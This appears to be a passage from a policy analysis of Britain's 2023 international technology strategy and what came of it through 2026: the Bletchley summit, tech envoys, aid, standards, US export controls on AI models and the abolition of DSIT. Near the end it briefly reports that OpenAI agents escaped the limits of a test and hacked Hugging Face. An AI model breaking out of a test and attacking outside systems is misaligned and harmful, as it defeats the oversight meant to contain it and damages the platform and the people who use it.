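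Sunak called Britain's AI Safety Institute the world's first such body, but Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, announced an American institute at Bletchley the day before the British one launched. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) took this as a sign that Washington would not hand much leadership to Britain. The two governments also differed in emphasis, and ITPro Today described Sunak's rhetoric as focused on doomsday scenarios. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, reported complaints before the summit about its narrow guest list and focus on hypothetical dangers, though he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

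### How much the March text foreshadowed

The table sets the main outcomes beside the closest wording in the strategy.

| Outcome at Bletchley | Closest wording in March 2023 | Foreshadowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of risk | Develop "the global understanding of the long-term risks of emerging technologies" | Yes |
| A guest list that included China | An "inclusive international dialogue", but an early response with "key allies" | Partly |
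| An international scientific report | Only the general aim of understanding risks | No |
| Government testing of models | Support for assurance techniques and technical standards | No |
| The AI Safety Institute | A "horizon-scanning function" shared between departments | No |

The first match is close. Ministers' security priorities included getting partners to understand long-term risks and "agree on the future collective action needed", and in June Sunak's office described a summit to consider AI's risks and reduce them through "internationally coordinated action". The testing row is more debatable. Assurance does include ways of testing AI, but the strategy treated it as a tool for governing AI without regulation and did not suggest that civil servants would examine unreleased models themselves.

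A strategy with dozens of promises is also likely to match something that happens later. Its passages on other technologies offer a rough check. Ministers promised to "lead the global definition of the risks and opportunities of quantum" and to lead the global debate on ethics in engineering biology. The wording was at least as ambitious as the line on AI dialogue, but Sunak did not hold a summit of world leaders on either subject in 2023.

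### Why the summit happened

On one reading, officials were carrying out a commitment ministers had already made. The government had worried about non-aligned AI since 2021, promised in March 2023 to start an international dialogue, and held one within eight months. This reading explains why Britain was ready to take the subject seriously. Two cabinet ministers had just published a position on long-term risk, so officials did not need to invent one in May.

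The other reading is that the summit came from Downing Street, in response to new models and public alarm. Most of the evidence favours it. Sunak dealt with the companies himself, his own representatives ran the negotiations, and his government justified the summit by citing events since the strategy. Officials did not mention the strategy in the June announcement, the September objectives, the Bletchley Declaration or the press release launching the institute. The July release is the only official text known to mention both the strategy and the summit, and no minister or official is known to have said that the strategy led to the summit. These omissions alone are weak evidence, since governments often fail to cite their own papers, but these officials did cite other work, including the white paper in May and the National AI Strategy in July.

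Alarm about AI probably mattered less than some accounts suggest. If TIME is right that Britain was already planning the summit on 24 May, the extinction declaration of 30 May cannot have prompted it, though it may well have helped Sunak justify the event and attract participants. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and direct contact with the AI companies are more likely causes.

The strategy is therefore best read as an early sign of officials' thinking. Sunak would probably still have held a summit without it. The implementation plan promised in March could change that judgement if it showed the FCDO or DSIT organising a dialogue on AI risk before Sunak met the company heads.

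## What became of the commitments, 2023 to December 2026

The first of the strategy's ten actions included an implementation plan, which would have been the easiest place to check progress on the other nine. In March 2025 an MP asked DSIT whether it was following the strategy. Feryal Clark, a minister in the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, replied that the department "remains supportive" of the four principles and still prioritised the five critical technologies. Her answer, reproduced on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (*Science and Technology*, 2025), did not say yes or no and did not mention a plan. Ministers had never promised to publish one, so officials may have written it and kept it internal. Without a published plan, outsiders have to follow each promise separately through parliamentary answers and committee hearings.

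### Envoys and the overseas network

A week after the strategy appeared, Foreign Office minister Andrew Mitchell said that Britain had one Tech Envoy, Joe White in San Francisco, and intended to recruit another for the Indo-Pacific, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Promotion* (2023). When an MP asked in 2024 whether there would be more, the Foreign Office said that it was recruiting an envoy for North America but gave no total. The rest of its answer, also on Parallel Parliament, repeated Mitchell's sentence about creating "the world's most extensive and capable technology diplomacy network". White already covered Silicon Valley, so the new recruit may have been his successor rather than an additional envoy.

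On 17 March 2026, two ministers and an official from each of their departments gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry into science diplomacy (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Seema Malhotra, the FCDO minister for the Indo-Pacific, described the Science and Technology Network, a group of diplomats separate from the Tech Envoys. The FCDO and DSIT had formed the network in 2025 and paid for it jointly, and it had around 130 staff in 65 locations. None of the witnesses mentioned Tech Envoys, and the MPs did not ask about them.

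The older Science and Innovation Network had 200 staff across 40 posts in 2022. The average post may therefore have shrunk from five people to two as the network spread to more places, but the two figures may not be comparable because departments can count part-time and locally hired staff differently. A single officer who knows the local laboratories can still introduce a British company to the right people, and Malhotra said the network had been pivotal in putting together an AI summit in Malaysia in autumn 2025. But one or two people cannot follow five technologies closely, and ministers had also promised to increase technical expertise in embassies.

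The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons in July 2026 that witnesses had unanimously supported the network's work, but that there were concerns about how much support it was getting from the FCDO. She could not remember the network's new name, according to Beyond the Vote's record of the debate, *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

### Aid and the Technology Centre of Expertise

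The Technology Centre of Expertise, which was to advise developing countries, reached at least the business case stage. According to Parallel Parliament, the FCDO told Parliament in 2024 that it had selected four pilot projects in Africa and Asia and was close to hiring an outside partner. The partner would design the programme, review the pilots and map the British expertise available. The full programme was to launch in 2025.

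In February 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, announced that aid would fall from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence. The centre would have launched as the FCDO was looking for savings. At the March 2026 hearing MPs questioned the witnesses at some length about science paid for from the aid budget, and nobody mentioned the centre. It may have opened quietly or under another name, but a full programme that had started on time would have been an obvious example for ministers to give.

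More is known about aid-funded research, the strategy's eighth action. Nathanael Bevan, the FCDO's director of global technology, told the committee that the government had set aside £1.7 billion over four years, or about £425 million a year. Five departments would share it under four priorities: global health, climate, inclusive growth, and humanitarian crises and conflict. Technology is a means of pursuing these priorities rather than a separate one.

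Patrick Vallance, the science minister, said that science spending had fallen in proportion to total aid. He measured the fall in aid from 0.7% of national income, a target that an earlier government had abandoned before the strategy was written. Measured from the 0.5% that applied in March 2023, the cut to aid is 40%. Vallance argued that departments now spent the money far more coherently. He admitted that the cuts had done harm, but had no figure when an MP asked how many grants and jobs had gone.

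### Standards and the international forums

Britain's work on technical standards continued under both governments. Vallance told the committee that standards were "the unloved part" of technology policy and could determine what happened for decades. Rhys Bowen, a DSIT director, said a team in his department coordinated the work with the telecoms regulator Ofcom, BSI and others, and used British companies and consultants in the technical bodies, for example on 6G mobile networks. The government was also strengthening its diplomatic posts in Geneva, for work with the ITU, and in Paris, for work with the OECD, where AI standards were a recent concern.

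Extra staff in those two cities would be a practical step towards what ministers promised in 2023, though it is unclear how large a step. Onwurah, a former telecoms engineer who thought Britain had ceded ground on standards to private companies, asked how many people worked on standards. Bowen told her where the team was based but did not give its size.

Britain did not have to seek re-election to the ITU's council until 2026, because it was one of eight Western European members elected for 2023 to 2026 (ITU, 2022). In November 2025 the UK government published its case for another term, *UK candidate for ITU Council (Region B)* (2025), which stressed Britain's support for consensus and the ITU's work on standards, radio spectrum and digital divides. Britain's say over the ITU's budget and priorities after 2026 depends on re-election.

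The other forums changed more. The OECD's Global Forum on Technology, which ministers had promised to champion, started work, and Malhotra called Britain a leading member. GPAI, the AI partnership in which ministers had wanted more influence, merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. Britain could pursue the same aims at the OECD, but no longer through a separate AI body that it could help build up.

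The Council of Europe finished its AI convention, and Britain signed it on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, along with the United States and the EU. This is one of the clearer successes among the strategy's AI priorities, but the convention has limited practical force because it binds only states that ratify it, exempts national security, and gives each government some choice over how to apply it to private companies.

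### The AI dialogue after Bletchley

The promised dialogue on AI risk continued, but Britain gradually lost control of the agenda. In May 2024 it co-hosted a summit with South Korea in Seoul, where 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. France broadened the subject to jobs, investment and the environment when it held the next summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement there on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain, which had asked for an "inclusive" dialogue in 2023, refused to sign, as did the United States. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Days later ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work, to concentrate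 on threats such as cyber attacks and weapons. India held a fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to hold the next in Geneva in 2027.

### What Labour kept

Labour neither withdrew the strategy nor formally replaced it. In April 2025 it published its own version of the Science and Technology Framework, the domestic plan on which the strategy had been based. The UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025) kept the ten strands and the five technologies, though it renamed future telecoms "advanced connectivity technologies". It included the four principles in one sentence, which said technology should be "open, responsible, secure, and resilient". So the second action, building those principles into other policies, had some success even after the government changed.

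Conservative ministers had argued in 2023 that hostile states might write the rules of technology, but Labour's passage on regulation and standards was mostly about sparing companies red tape and did not mention foreign rivals or the bodies that set standards. In her answer in March 2025, Clark gave £3.8 billion of investment in Britain by the American company Oracle as an example of international collaboration. That fits the strategy's aim of attracting foreign capital, but she did not suggest that British diplomats had brought it about.

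The government published a new industrial strategy two months after the framework. Its plan for the digital and technology sector listed six "frontier technologies", the same five plus cyber security.

The sixth action, a prioritised set of partnerships with other countries, is hard to find in any of this. In April 2026 an MP asked what science diplomacy contributed to technological sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to rely on a technology without another country's permission. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, listed partnerships with the United States, the EU, Japan, India, South Korea, Switzerland, France and Germany, according to Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2026). He did not rank them or say what each was for. As evidence of impact, he noted that papers with foreign co-authors are cited more often, which is a good reason to collaborate but has little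 to do with sovereignty.

### Own-collaborate-access in practice

Vallance helped devise own-collaborate-access as the government's chief scientific adviser, and he was still using it in 2026. He told the committee in March that Britain wanted to own quantum technologies and fusion energy (fusion was not among the five critical technologies of 2023). Britain could not completely own AI, he said, so it would have to collaborate and work out which parts it needed at home.

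The government planned to spend £1 billion on quantum research, grants and skills during the current spending period, and promised a further £1 billion to buy a quantum computer larger than anyone could yet supply. Vallance argued that a large order attracts far more private investment than a grant, because investors can see a customer. For AI, a new Sovereign AI Unit had £500 million to invest in British companies.

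Two MPs doubted that "own" meant much. Martin Wrigley pointed out that Universal Quantum, a company in Sussex, had built a prototype with German government money, while British centres were to work with a Google chip. George Freeman, a former science minister, thought quantum was too big a field for Britain to own, and that the country should choose parts of it, as Germany had done. Vallance replied that the next step was to look at which companies and components were British strengths. That step would seem to belong before the decision to put quantum in the "own" category, as a basis for it.

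### The committee's verdict

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July 2026, after five public hearings and more than 50 written submissions. The MPs focused on health, quantum and space rather than AI. They concluded that the government had no coherent framework setting out its priority technologies, its priority partners and what it wanted from working with them. They called its approach to international agreements "opportunistic" and warned that it risked "substituting activity for strategy". Another Commons committee had complained of incoherence four years earlier, and the 2023 strategy was meant to help fix this.

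Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026) reported that the MPs also found no reference to own-collaborate-access in any of Labour's publications. Vallance had used the scheme freely when he appeared before them, but companies deciding what to build cannot be expected to read committee transcripts. Onwurah told the Commons that the scheme was a useful foundation, but that the government applied it at too high a level to guide decisions.

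Starmer declined to publish more because, he said, a list of technologies in need of British investment would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". MPs answered that China and Russia probably knew the weaknesses already, and that the secrecy mainly kept British companies uninformed. They suggested sharing sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. That seems a fair compromise, because companies need to know what the government intends to buy but don't need a full list of Britain's weaknesses.

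Judging by the March evidence, the verdict is a little harsh on the government's activity and about right on its strategy. Ministers could point to the relaunched network, extra staff in Geneva and Paris, better coordination of aid research and a commitment to buy quantum technology. But they gave no way to tell which partnerships mattered most or what would count as success. MPs asked for a published strategy with criteria for choosing partners and separate approaches to the United States, the EU, the Commonwealth, other middle powers and competitors such as China and Russia.

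### American limits on AI models

Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* summarised the MPs' account of American restrictions on AI models. The MPs said the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, in effect barring anyone who was not a US citizen, and had then restricted OpenAI's latest models to a small group of approved American organisations. Onwurah called the Anthropic decision a "watershed moment" and said it proved that there was a kill switch.

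The own-collaborate-access framework had not prepared Britain well for these restrictions. In 2021 ministers had worried about depending on suppliers outside the country's alliances, but these came from allies. Collaborating on AI, as Vallance proposed, requires Britain's partners to keep sharing. The government argued that Britain could have a sovereign capability without owning every layer of a technology, because a country that makes a component others need can use it as leverage to bargain for the rest. But users lose access immediately, and bargaining to restore it takes time. Onwurah doubted that leverage would be enough.

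Full independence is not a realistic alternative, as Vallance had conceded for AI. On 8 July the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the committee that she would like sovereign capability in frontier models, computer chips and computing power. Onwurah welcomed the clarity. However, £500 million will not buy those three things, which make up most of an AI industry.

The restrictions also affect the arrangement made at Bletchley, under which British officials negotiated early access to new models directly with the companies. If export controls cover unreleased models, the AI Security Institute may also need the US government's permission, unless allied testers are exempt. The US can tighten or lift such limits without consulting the UK, so the MPs' argument holds however long these restrictions last.

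### After DSIT

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, thirteen days after the report came out, and immediately abolished DSIT, one of the two departments that had presented the strategy. Kendall left the government. Most of DSIT merged with the business department, while responsibility for digital policy went back to the culture department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026).

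At least three ministers now share responsibility for the strategy's subject. Ed Miliband became Foreign Secretary (Prime Minister's Office, *Ministerial Appointments*, 2026). Jonathan Reynolds took over the business brief, with science added (Jones, *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT*, 2026). Narayan was promoted to Minister for AI, attending Cabinet, with a role in both the Cabinet Office and Reynolds's new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Having a minister for AI attend Cabinet is closer to what MPs had wanted in 2022 than anything in the strategy, although his post covers only one of its five technologies.

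The reorganisation left DSIT's staff uncertain. Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that in early August Onwurah was still asking which departments would take which teams, because ministers had not confirmed press reports. The standards team and DSIT's share of the overseas network both needed a new department. On 8 September, three cabinet ministers wrote to a Lords committee about the changes.

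Governments have two months to respond to a Commons committee report, so the response to the science diplomacy report was due in early September. None is known to have appeared by December 2026. The delay may be because the department that would have written it no longer existed, but the government still had a duty to respond.

In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had helped to negotiate the Bletchley summit, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research agency that funds work on AI.

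In a letter to another Commons committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government's overriding priority was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He was discussing domestic regulation and did not mention an international strategy. The closest equivalent in preparation was a soft power strategy that the FCDO had begun under Starmer. At the March hearing, Freddie van Mierlo, a Liberal Democrat MP, complained that it did not yet mention science or innovation.
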